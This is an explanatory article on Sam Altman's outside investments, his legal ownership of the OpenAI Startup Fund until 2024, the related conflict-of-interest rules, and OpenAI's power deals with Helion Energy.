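# Sam Altman's outside investments and conflicts of interest as chief executive of OpenAI

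## Altman's investments and the rules on conflicts of interest

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and has been its chief executive since 2019. He is also one of Silicon Valley's most active private investors. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that, by his own estimate, he and his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies. He holds no OpenAI shares in his own name, so most of his known wealth is in these other companies. Some of them sell to OpenAI, buy from it or have sought its money.

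The overlap gives Altman conflicts of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when he decides something for an organisation while holding a private stake that could sway the decision, whether or not it does, so even a scrupulous person can have conflicts. Self-dealing means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the organisation's expense. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later sued the company, and a group of state attorneys general have accused Altman of self-dealing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman rejects Musk's claims, and no court has found that he engaged in self-dealing.

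### How the portfolio grew

Altman came to investing through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that gives young companies a little money and a few months of advice in return for a small share in each. He joined its first intake in 2005 with Loopt, a location-sharing company that later sold for little more than it had raised. The discussion site Reddit was in the same intake. Altman became Y Combinator's president in 2014 and left in 2019 to run OpenAI (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*). His years there brought him into contact with hundreds of companies when their shares were cheapest.

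The number of companies Altman has backed depends on which deals are counted. PitchBook, a firm that tracks venture capital, found 125 personal investments since 2010, two dozen more by entities connected with him, and another 280 deals on which he acted as lead partner for Y Combinator, according to Gulf News. The total is about 430, close to Altman's own estimate of 400. Jin and colleagues attribute the 400 to Altman and his funds rather than to Y Combinator, but if his estimate includes the incubator's deals, he has much money at stake in considerably fewer companies.

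Altman has invested in many companies, but much of the money went into two. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant, and he put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on lengthening human life. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he "took all my liquid net worth and put it into these two companies".

Altman holds much of the rest through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he set up in 2012 with his brother Jack. A venture fund has a general partner, who controls it and picks the investments, and limited partners, who supply money and have little say. Those who run a fund normally keep a share of its profit, often 20%, called carried interest. Hydrazine invests Altman's own money and that of others, including the investor Peter Thiel, according to The Information. Altman also launched a second vehicle, Apollo Projects,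 with his brothers Jack and Max. It backs what its website describes as "moonshots". Massa and Galpotthawela traced $1.2 billion to the Hydrazine funds and $434 million to Apollo Projects in March 2024. By then the holdings were managed by a family office, a private firm that looks after one family's wealth.

The largest known outside investor in Altman's funds is the University of Michigan. Public records obtained for *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) show that the university's endowment put $75 million into Hydrazine's fourth fund in the first half of 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. The endowment had earlier put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects, for a total of almost $199 million. It had also invested directly in OpenAI. A manager at the endowment said Michigan was the only outside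 investor in the fourth fund and described the investment as part of a long relationship. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Altman "spends only a small fraction of his time investing" and keeps the board informed.

An executive who runs a fund for others ordinarily owes loyalty to its investors as well as to his employer. He therefore cannot turn down a profitable deal that would embarrass his employer as easily as he could if he were investing only his own savings. When a company in such a fund negotiates with OpenAI, Altman may owe duties to both OpenAI and the fund's investors, in addition to having a private interest in the company.

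Altman also invests borrowed money. Jin and colleagues found that he had drawn on a credit line from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime bank, to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. Business Today (2026), relaying later reporting by the Journal, adds that he pledged start-up shares to the bank as security. Such borrowing lets an investor raise cash without selling shares and keep all of the gain if they rise. If they fall, he still owes the full debt, and the lender can usually ask for more security or for repayment. Jin and colleagues say the strategy is rare among venture capitalists because so many young companies fail. It bears on conflicts of interest because a borrower has a stronger reason than a debt-free owner to want his holdings to keep their value.

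Massa and Galpotthawela estimated Altman's fortune at $2 billion or more in March 2024, leaving out private companies, such as Musk's Neuralink, where they could not establish the size of his stake. Jin and colleagues valued the holdings he controlled early that year at $2.8 billion or more, and by May 2026 Forbes estimated his net worth at $4 billion. Private shares have no market price, so these estimates rely largely on what investors paid in the latest funding round.

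### The holdings shown in court

The best public evidence of overlap between these investments and OpenAI's business comes from Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters reported the values of these holdings as of 31 December 2025.

| Company | Business | Value of Altman's holding |
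|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips for AI | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Discussion site | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Lattice (listed as Degree) | Staff-management software | Not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
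| Formation Bio (listed as Trialspark) | AI-based drug development | Not reported |

The four reported values total about $2.6 billion, and Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion makes up roughly two-thirds of that. Helion has no revenue, and its $5.4 billion valuation comes from private investors. Altman would own about 31% of the company if both figures rest on the same valuation. His $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is about 0.1% of the total. Both stakes count as conflicts of interest, but the Helion stake creates a stronger temptation, and a count of "nine companies" doesn't show that difference.

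A year-end snapshot also doesn't show what Altman held when the deals took place. It lists Reddit with no figure beside it, but Altman's stake was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. Reddit agreed a content partnership with OpenAI that same year. Lattice was co-founded by Altman's brother Jack, and a family tie can create a conflict even when the shareholding is modest.

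The document covered only companies that had done business with OpenAI. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 80 investments by Altman and found that more than 10 of the companies had at least discussed deals with OpenAI. Talks that fail still take up staff time, and a chief executive can favour a company during talks by getting it a meeting that other suppliers would not get. The number of companies with completed business is therefore a minimum count of possible conflicts.

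### Pay and equity at OpenAI

OpenAI pays Altman little. *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the Form 990 that OpenAI filed with the Internal Revenue Service for 2024, lists $65,638 in reportable pay for Altman (widely quoted as about $66,000) and $48,036 in "other compensation", which usually means benefits. Four of OpenAI's outside directors each received $140,000 or more that year. *Openai Inc*, ProPublica's summary of the nonprofit's returns, shows zero pay for Altman from 2016 to 2018 and a total of about $331,000 in reportable pay from 2019 to 2024. Altman has said that he takes "whatever the minimum for health insurance is" (Carson and Metz 2024, *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*).

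Whether Altman has a stake in OpenAI is more contested. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. He also had none of the profit participation units that OpenAI gave some employees instead of shares, a spokesman told Massa and Galpotthawela. But on the witness stand in May 2026, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator's investment in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers responded in a brief that Molo had put forward "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in cross-examination, according to Tech Brew.

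The 2023 statement is accurate if "equity" means direct equity (shares in one's own name), but incomplete if it covers any financial interest. A senator trying to find out whether Altman would profit from OpenAI's growth would probably have wanted to hear about the fund. Altman now describes the interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", which may well be right as a percentage. The dollar value is harder to judge. At the valuation of around $850 billion that Business Today cites, a 0.01% share of OpenAI would be worth $85 million. That percentage is only an example, as the size of Altman's share has not been published.

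In September 2024, reports spread that OpenAI might grant Altman 7% of the company, worth around $10 billion at the valuation it was then seeking. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) quotes a statement from Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, that directors had discussed whether equity for Altman would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Altman told employees that the reports of a giant stake were "just not true".

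Two years later Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview published that October in which he called going without equity a mistake. He said that most people do not think about the world that way, and that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

### What the missing equity does to his incentives

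Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI can be seen as a safeguard or as a source of conflict, and both views are partly right. In the favourable view, a chief executive without shares has no personal reason to put OpenAI's profit ahead of its charitable mission. Jin and colleagues report that Altman gave this explanation himself, saying he did not want the pull of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. In the critical view, if Altman earns almost nothing from OpenAI, his fortune depends on his outside companies, and OpenAI is now large enough to change their value by choosing them as partners.

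Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by one dollar, which raises the supplier's value by a dollar and lowers OpenAI's by the same amount. If Altman owns a share *s* of the supplier and a share *e* of OpenAI, his net gain is *s − e* dollars. With no stake in OpenAI and 31% of the supplier, roughly his holding in Helion, he would gain 31 cents on each dollar overpaid. With a 7% stake in OpenAI, he would still gain 24 cents. Altman and his entities held 7.6% of Reddit in mid-2024, according to Jin and colleagues, so he would gain 7.6 cents on each dollar overpaid to Reddit if he owned no OpenAI shares, and 0.6 cents if he owned 7% of OpenAI.

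So equity in OpenAI would have nearly cancelled the incentive for Reddit but reduced it only slightly for Helion. It would also have brought back the motive that Altman said he wanted to avoid. Among other things, the calculation leaves out that a contract with a famous customer can raise a start-up's valuation by much more than the profit on the contract, which would make the outside stake matter more than the formula implies. The calculation also covers only incentives and is not evidence that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

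In response to such criticism, Altman told an interviewer in 2026 that he used to be very motivated by money but that there is no more "stuff" he wants, and that he does the job because it is the most interesting and impactful in the world. That may be true, but rules on conflicts of interest exist because a board cannot check such a claim, and they apply equally to people who are telling the truth about their motives.

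### The ordinary safeguards

Companies and charities do not usually forbid conflicts of interest. Experienced people tend to have investments, and sometimes the insider's company really is the best supplier. The usual approach is to take the decision away from the person with the stake, in four steps:

1. Disclosure. The person tells the board what he owns, in which company and roughly how much it is worth, before any talks begin. He updates the list at least once a year.
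2. Recusal. He steps out of the decision, and properly out of the negotiation behind it as well.
3. Approval by people without an interest. Directors who have no stake in the other company, and who do not depend on the person who has, decide whether to go ahead.
4. A fairness check. Those directors compare the terms with what an unconnected supplier would offer, through rival bids or an outside valuation, and keep a written record of their reasons.

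The other three steps depend on the first, disclosure, because directors cannot ask someone to step aside from a deal if they do not know he has a stake in it. Disclosure was one of the points at issue when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Recusal is the hardest step for a chief executive. A director can leave the room for one agenda item, but when a chief executive does so, he hands the negotiation to people whose pay and careers he controls and who know which company he owns shares in. He may also have proposed the partnership, or set the strategy that made it attractive, well before anybody thought of recusal, so recusing himself only from the final vote leaves most of his influence in place. The third and fourth steps therefore need people outside his chain of command.

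Altman said in a 2023 interview, which Mathews quotes, that his rule is to avoid investments that are directly an issue for the company you run and to disclose everything. Disclosure is the standard first step in handling a conflict of interest. Taken literally, the rule about which investments to avoid is stricter than most corporate policies, and the list of nine companies is hard to reconcile with it. Altman could fairly answer that he bought several of the stakes years before OpenAI had any business with the companies. He first invested in Helion in 2015, for example, the year OpenAI was founded.

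OpenAI's stated practice includes most of the four steps. In its return for 2024, the nonprofit reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year, and monitored and enforced compliance. It counted all of its nine voting directors except Altman as independent. Quartz reported in 2024 that, according to Taylor, a "fully independent audit committee" reviews all potential conflicts of directors and officers.

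### What the law requires

Three bodies of law apply to these arrangements. They differ in what they require and in how much of a deal must be made public.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law its directors and officers owe it a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests before their own. The duty also bars an officer from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the corporation. An officer's stake in another company does not by itself make a deal with that company unlawful. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute protects such a deal if directors without an interest in it approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts, or if the deal is fair to the corporation. Without informed, independent approval, the person with the interest generally has to prove in court that both the price and the process were fair. The four safeguards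 are largely a way to avoid having to prove this.

Shareholders in an ordinary company can sue over a breach of loyalty, but a charity normally has no shareholders, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing its directors. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Since 2025 OpenAI's business has been run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The corporation's directors and officers owe the same duty of loyalty.

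Under federal tax law, a charity engages in an "excess benefit transaction" when it gives an insider more than it receives in return. The insider then owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if he does not correct the transaction in time. The IRS presumes that a deal was fair, unless it can show otherwise, if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable transactions and recorded their reasons at the time. Charities report transactions with insiders on Form 990, which is public. If the transactions exceed certain thresholds, the charity must attach Schedule L, which has separate parts for excess benefits, loans, grants and business transactions.

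OpenAI answered "No" to every question for 2024 that would have triggered Schedule L, but those questions are narrow. The one on business transactions covers a company only if insiders and their families control more than 35% of it, and Altman's stake in Helion works out at about 31% on the values from the end of 2025. More importantly, the questions concern deals to which the nonprofit itself was a party. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, revenue of $691,271 and no contractor that it paid more than $100,000. Its subsidiaries did the real business, so it could truthfully answer "No" however many deals they made with Altman's companies. ProPublica's summary marks the returns for 2016 and 2017, when the nonprofit still employed the researchers itself, as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, but it does not identify the insiders. Altman and Musk were both directors in those years.

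Companies that sell shares to the public face the most demanding disclosure rule, Item 404 of Regulation S-K, issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule covers related-party transactions. A company must describe any deal it makes above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a holder of more than 5% of its shares or a close relative of one of these has a material interest, either directly or indirectly, such as through another company. It must name the person, state the dollar value of both the deal and the person's interest in it, and describe its policy for approving such deals. In an S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public, the description of these deals must go back three full financial years.

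Under Item 404, an interest is not material if it arises only from sitting on the other company's board, from owning less than 10% of it (counting the shares of all related persons together), or from both. The Reddit stake, at 7.6%, was below that threshold, while the Helion stake would be well above it. A complete Item 404 disclosure could therefore omit some of the nine companies from the trial, which OpenAI would then name only voluntarily or under another disclosure rule.

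OpenAI has taken the first step towards such an account by confidentially filing an S-1, which SEC staff can review but the public cannot. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) connects the filing with closer scrutiny of the company's related-party transactions. A company has to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. If OpenAI publishes in 2027, with 2026 as its latest full year, the account would have to go back to the start of 2024, the year of the Reddit partnership and of Helion's first agreement with OpenAI.

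### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI changed its legal form twice over the period in which these interests built up.

- 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2019: Altman leaves Y Combinator to become chief executive. OpenAI adds a for-profit arm with a cap on what investors can earn.
- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returns five days later, after employees protest, and most of the directors who removed him leave.
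- March 2024: Altman rejoins the board after an outside law firm completes its review of the dismissal. The new board announces a stronger conflict-of-interest policy.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation. The nonprofit takes the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business becomes OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that the foundation still controls, as set out in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation holds about 26% of the shares and Altman receives none.
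- June 2026: OpenAI announces that it has submitted a confidential S-1 and has not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Altman later rules out a listing in 2026.

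## The OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman legally owned until 2024

Altman was personally the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund until March 2024. OpenAI says this was a temporary formality and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him in 2023, says he did not tell the board that he owned it.

### How the fund was built

A company that runs a corporate venture fund normally puts up the money, owns the fund and keeps the gains, and it gets an early look at promising start-ups. Altman once called the OpenAI Startup Fund a "corporate venture fund", according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), but Quartz reported that OpenAI put no money into it. The money came from outside limited partners, including Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest commercial partner. OpenAI and its nonprofit also didn't own the fund.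 Axios describes outside investors as unusual but not unique for a corporate fund, and Altman's ownership as the real oddity.

The fund had three entities, all formed in Delaware in July 2021, according to Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, a dossier compiled from public filings. OpenAI Startup Fund I, a limited partnership, held the investors' money. A second entity served as its general partner, and the third was the management company, which in most venture firms employs the staff and collects the fees. Altman controlled the general partner and, through it, the partnership.

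The fund started raising money in October 2021 and had about $175 million from 14 investors by May 2023, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a review of the fund's regulatory filings in the corporate governance newsletter Non-GAAP Investing. The May 2023 filing gave Altman's title as "Manager of the General Partner". Another filing reported 742 beneficial owners, a number the newsletter could not reconcile with 14 investors. Some of the 14 may have been pooled vehicles representing many people, but this is a guess.

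Few of the 14 investors are known by name. One was the University of Michigan's endowment, which Mathews found had also invested in Altman's own fund, Hydrazine. Altman was therefore raising money for both funds from at least one of the same institutions. Venture capitalists often return to the same investors for years, but when a chief executive does this, it is harder to separate his interests from his company's. An endowment that wants to stay close to OpenAI has a reason to invest in Altman's own fund when he asks.

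### Control, investment decisions and profit

Altman's "owning" the fund could mean that he legally controlled it, chose its investments, or was entitled to part of its profit. The word caused so much confusion here because the same few people do all three in an ordinary venture firm, though a partnership agreement can divide these roles among different people.

Nobody disputes that Altman legally controlled the fund. A general partner signs the fund's contracts, holds its shares, decides when to sell them and is liable for its debts. This control matters even if the partner earns nothing from it. It nearly became a practical problem in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive but had no obvious way to take the fund from him. Axios asked whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping the fund had he stayed fired, and got no answer. Partnership agreements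 often let the limited partners replace a general partner, at least for serious misconduct. The best-known limited partner was Microsoft, which briefly hired Altman that week, as Fortune (2024) recalls.

There is less evidence about Altman's role in investment decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that he raised the money from the outside partners and made investment decisions. But Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, led several of its best-known deals. How they divided the work isn't public, so Altman may have picked companies himself or mostly approved Hathaway's proposals.

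Whether Altman stood to profit from the fund matters most for any charge of self-dealing, and OpenAI denies that he did. It told Axios, in a statement Quartz also carried, that the arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Taken at face value, the denial covers both of the usual ways to profit from a fund, which are investing one's own money and taking carried interest, the manager's share of the gain.

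A person can own a fund and have no financial interest in it, though some critics have found this hard to see. The fund's agreement can give the carried interest, the manager's share of the profits, to OpenAI or to other people, such as the staff who do the deals. It can also eliminate that share. The owner of the general partner is then much like a trustee, who holds property in his name but has no claim to its value. There is no public proof that the OpenAI Startup Fund worked this way, because OpenAI did not say in its statements to Axios who would receive the carried interest, and the agreements are private.

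The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* cites SEC filings that put the fund's gross assets at more than $325 million in early 2024. If $175 million grew to $325 million, the owner of an ordinary general partner might have earned $30 million, which is a normal carried interest of 20% on the $150 million gain. This is an illustration and not an estimate of what Altman earned, which OpenAI says was nothing.

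The $325 million may overstate the fund's gain. Gross assets are counted before subtracting debts, and they can include money that the fund has not yet invested or that investors have promised but not yet paid. If that money belongs to the original $175 million, it is in both figures and doesn't affect the gain. If investors promised more after May 2023, or the fund borrowed, the gain was smaller. With $50 million of new money, it would be $100 million, and the carried interest would be $20 million. Managers also usually collect carried interest only when a fund sells its holdings and pays its investors back, so most of the $30 million would have existed only on paper.

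An ordinary fund also pays its management company a yearly fee, often about 2% of the money investors have committed. On $175 million that would be $3.5 million a year, whether or not the investments did well. OpenAI hasn't published the fund's fee. If its denial is accurate, none of the fee went to Altman either.

A more dramatic claim about profit deserves less weight. A June 2023 class action against OpenAI, quoted by the newsletter Non-GAAP Investing, alleged that the fund had provided the initial money for OpenAI's for-profit business and that people in the fund had obtained a stake in OpenAI itself. If that were right, Altman would have controlled a vehicle holding OpenAI equity while telling the Senate he had none. But OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, two years before the fund existed, so the claim about initial money can hardly be true. The newsletter has only circumstantial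 evidence for the rest.

### The companies it backed

The fund's early portfolio included Descript, which makes video-editing software, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The Decoder also lists Speak, a language-learning app; Ambience, which sells AI software to doctors; and Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere. It credits Hathaway with those three investments, the one in Harvey, and the fund's accelerator, a programme that gives very young companies money and advice.

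None of these five companies is among the nine in the trial exhibit of Altman's holdings, which is mild evidence in his favour. Harvey and Cursor have both built products on OpenAI's models, so Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to list any shares he held in either. Speak comes closest to having a link to Altman, because it went through Y Combinator in 2017, when he was Y Combinator's president. It is not known whether he has an indirect interest in Speak through Y Combinator, as he has in OpenAI.

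So the public record contains no clear case in which the fund invested in a company that Altman already owned part of. The portfolio raises a different issue, the use of OpenAI's name. A start-up that builds on OpenAI's models would find it hard to turn down an investor called the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the fund's investors were presumably paying for that advantage, which OpenAI had created. If the manager's share of profit had gone to Altman, he would have been earning money from an asset of the organisation he ran, which would have been hard to reconcile with his duty of loyalty unless the board had approved it. If none went to him, that objection does not apply, and the remaining question is about his control of the fund.

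### How the ownership came to light

Altman's legal ownership of the fund was in public filings for years before many people noticed it. Axios reported it on 15 February 2024, citing federal securities filings. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had wanted to start quickly and that, because of its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". The spokesperson said OpenAI had always meant this to be temporary. The company added that it first had to establish a new board, and might then need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund.

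Six weeks later, OpenAI removed Altman as the fund's owner and put Hathaway in control, according to an SEC filing dated 29 March 2024. OpenAI called the earlier structure "a temporary arrangement" and said the change provided "further clarity".

Between those two dates, the newsletter reported that someone had filed papers with California's Secretary of State in April 2023 naming a newly formed company, Vespers Inc., as manager of the fund's general partner. The newsletter's author suspected that Vespers was a front company to hide transactions that Altman did not want people to connect with him, but acknowledged that he might be imagining it. OpenAI's spokesman told Business Insider that the documents were fabrications and that the company knew nothing of them until a journalist asked in July 2023, according to a summary in Best of AI's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175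 million startup fund* (2024).

OpenAI's version fits the dates better. The fund told the SEC in May 2023 that Altman was the manager, while California's records still listed Vespers, and the newsletter cites no transaction by Vespers. The episode still reflects badly on OpenAI, because for about three months the state's public record showed a stranger in charge of a $175 million fund with OpenAI's name on it, and nobody at the company seems to have noticed. In August, the record changed back. A board that was monitoring the general partner would probably have caught the error sooner, and would also have seen that the name on the record should have been Altman's.

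### What the board knew

Toner made the accusation in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. According to Fortune's summary, she said Altman did not tell the board that he owned the Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She gave this as one of the reasons the directors had stopped trusting him.

She says the directors didn't know that their chief executive owned the fund. They must have known that the fund existed, because OpenAI advertised it, but they had no particular reason to ask who owned it, since people assume that a corporate venture fund belongs to the corporation.

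Altman and OpenAI have responded in general terms, without specifically addressing the fund. When Musk's lawyer pressed him in May 2026 about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in, Altman testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI had said in December 2023 that he kept the board informed about his investing. Altman could have been open about a long list of shareholdings and still left out the fund, particularly if he thought of it as OpenAI's property rather than his own.

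Two points count in Altman's favour. The SEC filings carried his name, so he was not hiding the arrangement, and a director who looked could have found it. Toner also joined the board only in September 2021, some weeks after the fund's companies were formed, so it is conceivable that he told the directors of the time and that nobody told her. But disclosure rules exist so that directors don't have to search government databases for their own chief executive's interests. And if Altman did tell the board in the summer of 2021, he would have needed to do so again, at the latest when the fund began to take other people's money.

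The New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter, reported that some board members were concerned Altman was using the fund to "skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". This fits Toner's account better if the directors discovered his ownership themselves than if he told them early on. The published accounts don't establish when each director found out, so her charge rests mainly on her own word, against a general denial from Altman.

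If OpenAI is right that Altman had no share in the fund's profit, the fund did not make his claim to have no financial interest false. But the board would still have lacked a fact it needed. Directors considering whether to dismiss him would have wanted to know that he could take the company's venture arm with him if he left.

### Speed and tax as explanations

OpenAI's first explanation was that putting the fund in Altman's name was faster. That is believable for 2021, because giving the fund to OpenAI would have meant deciding where it belonged in a structure with a nonprofit on top and a capped-profit company underneath. But OpenAI had time to change the owner of one company in the two years and eight months between the formation of the companies and the filing that removed Altman. During that time the fund raised $175 million and invested in a string of companies. OpenAI's representatives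 also told venture capitalists that they were looking for an experienced investor to run it and would soon raise a much larger second fund, The Information reported.

Waiting for a new board explains the last few months of the delay, but not the two years before Altman's dismissal. OpenAI had an interim board from November 2023 until new directors joined in March 2024, and the transfer followed within weeks.

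Altman gave another reason at the trial, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered it live for The Verge. He testified that he "temporarily held the gp position" because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held it. He also said he never received any money from the fund.

The tax explanation, unlike the first, gives a reason for choosing Altman over another executive. It could also explain why the arrangement lasted, since a tax problem, unlike a rush to get started, does not go away after a few months. It is compatible with what OpenAI said in 2024, because "our structure" could well have included a tax problem. But in the reported testimony he did not explain how the tax would have arisen or who would have owed it. Bloomberg reported that Altman had an indirect interest through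 Y Combinator, so "without OpenAI equity" must mean without direct equity, which may be all that matters for tax.

Hathaway's role is a harder problem for the tax explanation, which covers only why no other executive could hold the position. Hathaway was a partner in the fund from the start, and he took it over in 2024. If he could hold it then without a tax problem, it is hard to see why he couldn't have held it in 2021 or 2022. Perhaps he owned OpenAI equity earlier, or lawyers later found a way around the difficulty. Either would resolve the problem, and OpenAI could say if one of them is true.

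There is some evidence that OpenAI was moving away from using Altman's name before the press took an interest. Venture funds often raise extra money for a single investment through a separate partnership, called a special purpose vehicle. The Startup Fund's first such vehicle dates from December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, according to Ithildin, and Hathaway signed for it. The notice of that offering, SEC's *Form D* (2024), was filed on 2 February 2024, thirteen days before the Axios report. This supports OpenAI's claim that it did not mean to keep the fund in Altman's name permanently, but it also suggests that using someone else's name was not very difficult.

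Speed and tax don't justify keeping directors in the dark. If anything, they are reasons to inform them. When a company puts an asset in its chief executive's name for convenience, a careful lawyer would want board approval, a signed statement that he holds it for the company's benefit, and a date or event on which he must hand it back. Those documents would have cost little, and they would have settled what would happen if he were fired, a question OpenAI left unanswered in 2024. They may exist, but if so, it is odd that OpenAI has not produced them, because they would remove most of the suspicion about Altman.

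His statement that he never received money from the fund is some evidence, because he made it under oath. It is narrower than OpenAI's denial of any financial interest, because a person can have a right to future profit years before receiving any money. If both statements are true, they rule out self-dealing in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing in Musk's suit, nonetheless lists the fund's partnership, general partner and management company among the defendants, with the same lawyers as Altman.

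### After the transfer

The transfer in March 2024 moved the fund from Altman to another individual, Hathaway. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024), citing TechCrunch, describes Hathaway as having received legal control, so OpenAI still did not own its venture arm. The change was still an improvement, because Hathaway neither ran OpenAI nor sat on its board. More special purpose vehicles followed. Ithildin counts six by August 2025, the first five of which raised about $129 million in total, and finds Altman's name on none of the offering notices.

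VCBeast lists the second fund at $400 million, with a first sale on 11 August 2026 and Hathaway as general partner. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied all the money from its own balance sheet, which makes the fund much closer to an ordinary corporate venture fund than the first. There are no outside investors for Altman to court, and the gains don't have to be shared with Microsoft or a university endowment.

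It also changes who bears the loss from a bad investment. The first fund's losses fell on its limited partners, while the second fund's fall on OpenAI and, through it, on the charity that owns about a quarter of the company. If the second fund buys into a company in which Altman has a stake, OpenAI's own money will raise the value of his shares, and OpenAI's directors will need to know about the stake before the fund invests.

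## Helion, the fusion company that sought contracts and money from OpenAI

Helion Energy is by far the largest of Altman's known holdings, and he has proposed at least twice that OpenAI do business with it. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. By the spring of 2026 he had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. OpenAI turned down the investment but signed agreements in 2024 and 2026 that let it buy electricity from Helion's power plants, none of which is running yet. Altman says he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion.

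### Investor and chairman

David Kirtley, now Helion's chief executive, and three colleagues founded the company in 2013. Altman testified that he was friends with the founders and first invested in 2015, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal dates his shareholding to 2014, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). The Journal may have counted the share that Y Combinator, which Altman then ran, took when Helion joined the incubator, but this is a guess.

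Whichever date is right, Altman bought his first Helion shares before OpenAI had any use for a power supplier, so he can't have been planning to send Helion OpenAI's business. His intentions are a little less clear for 2021, when he invested another $375 million after running OpenAI for two years. But ChatGPT did not exist yet, and OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft.

The 2021 round raised $500 million, so Altman supplied three-quarters of it. He had become chairman of Helion's board in 2015, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, and he stayed on the board until March 2026. The chairmanship made his conflict worse, because it gave him a duty of loyalty to Helion as well as to OpenAI. One person cannot bargain loyally for both sides of a power contract, because the buyer wants a low price and stiff penalties for late delivery, and the seller wants the opposite.

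### What Helion has and has not shown

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Most fusion companies plan to use the heat to boil water and drive a turbine, but Helion wants to generate electricity directly. Its machines form two rings of plasma (gas so hot that the electrons have come loose from the nuclei), fire them at each other and squeeze the merged plasma with magnets. The plasma then pushes back against the magnetic field, which induces an electric current in the magnets' coils.

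This design is attractive because each pulse should return most of the electricity it uses, so a fairly small amount of fusion could produce a surplus. Its weakness is that the surplus depends on how efficiently the coils recover electricity. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a pulse uses 100 units of electricity and fusion adds 20. If the coils recover 95% of the 120 units, the machine gets back 114 and has 14 to sell. If they recover 80%, it gets back 96 and has lost 4.

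Helion has built seven prototypes. It announced that the latest, Polaris, ran on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and reached plasma temperatures above 150 million °C. Polaris was the first privately funded machine to use that fuel. These are engineering achievements, but a high temperature doesn't mean that a machine produces more electricity than it consumes, and Helion has not shown that any of its machines does.

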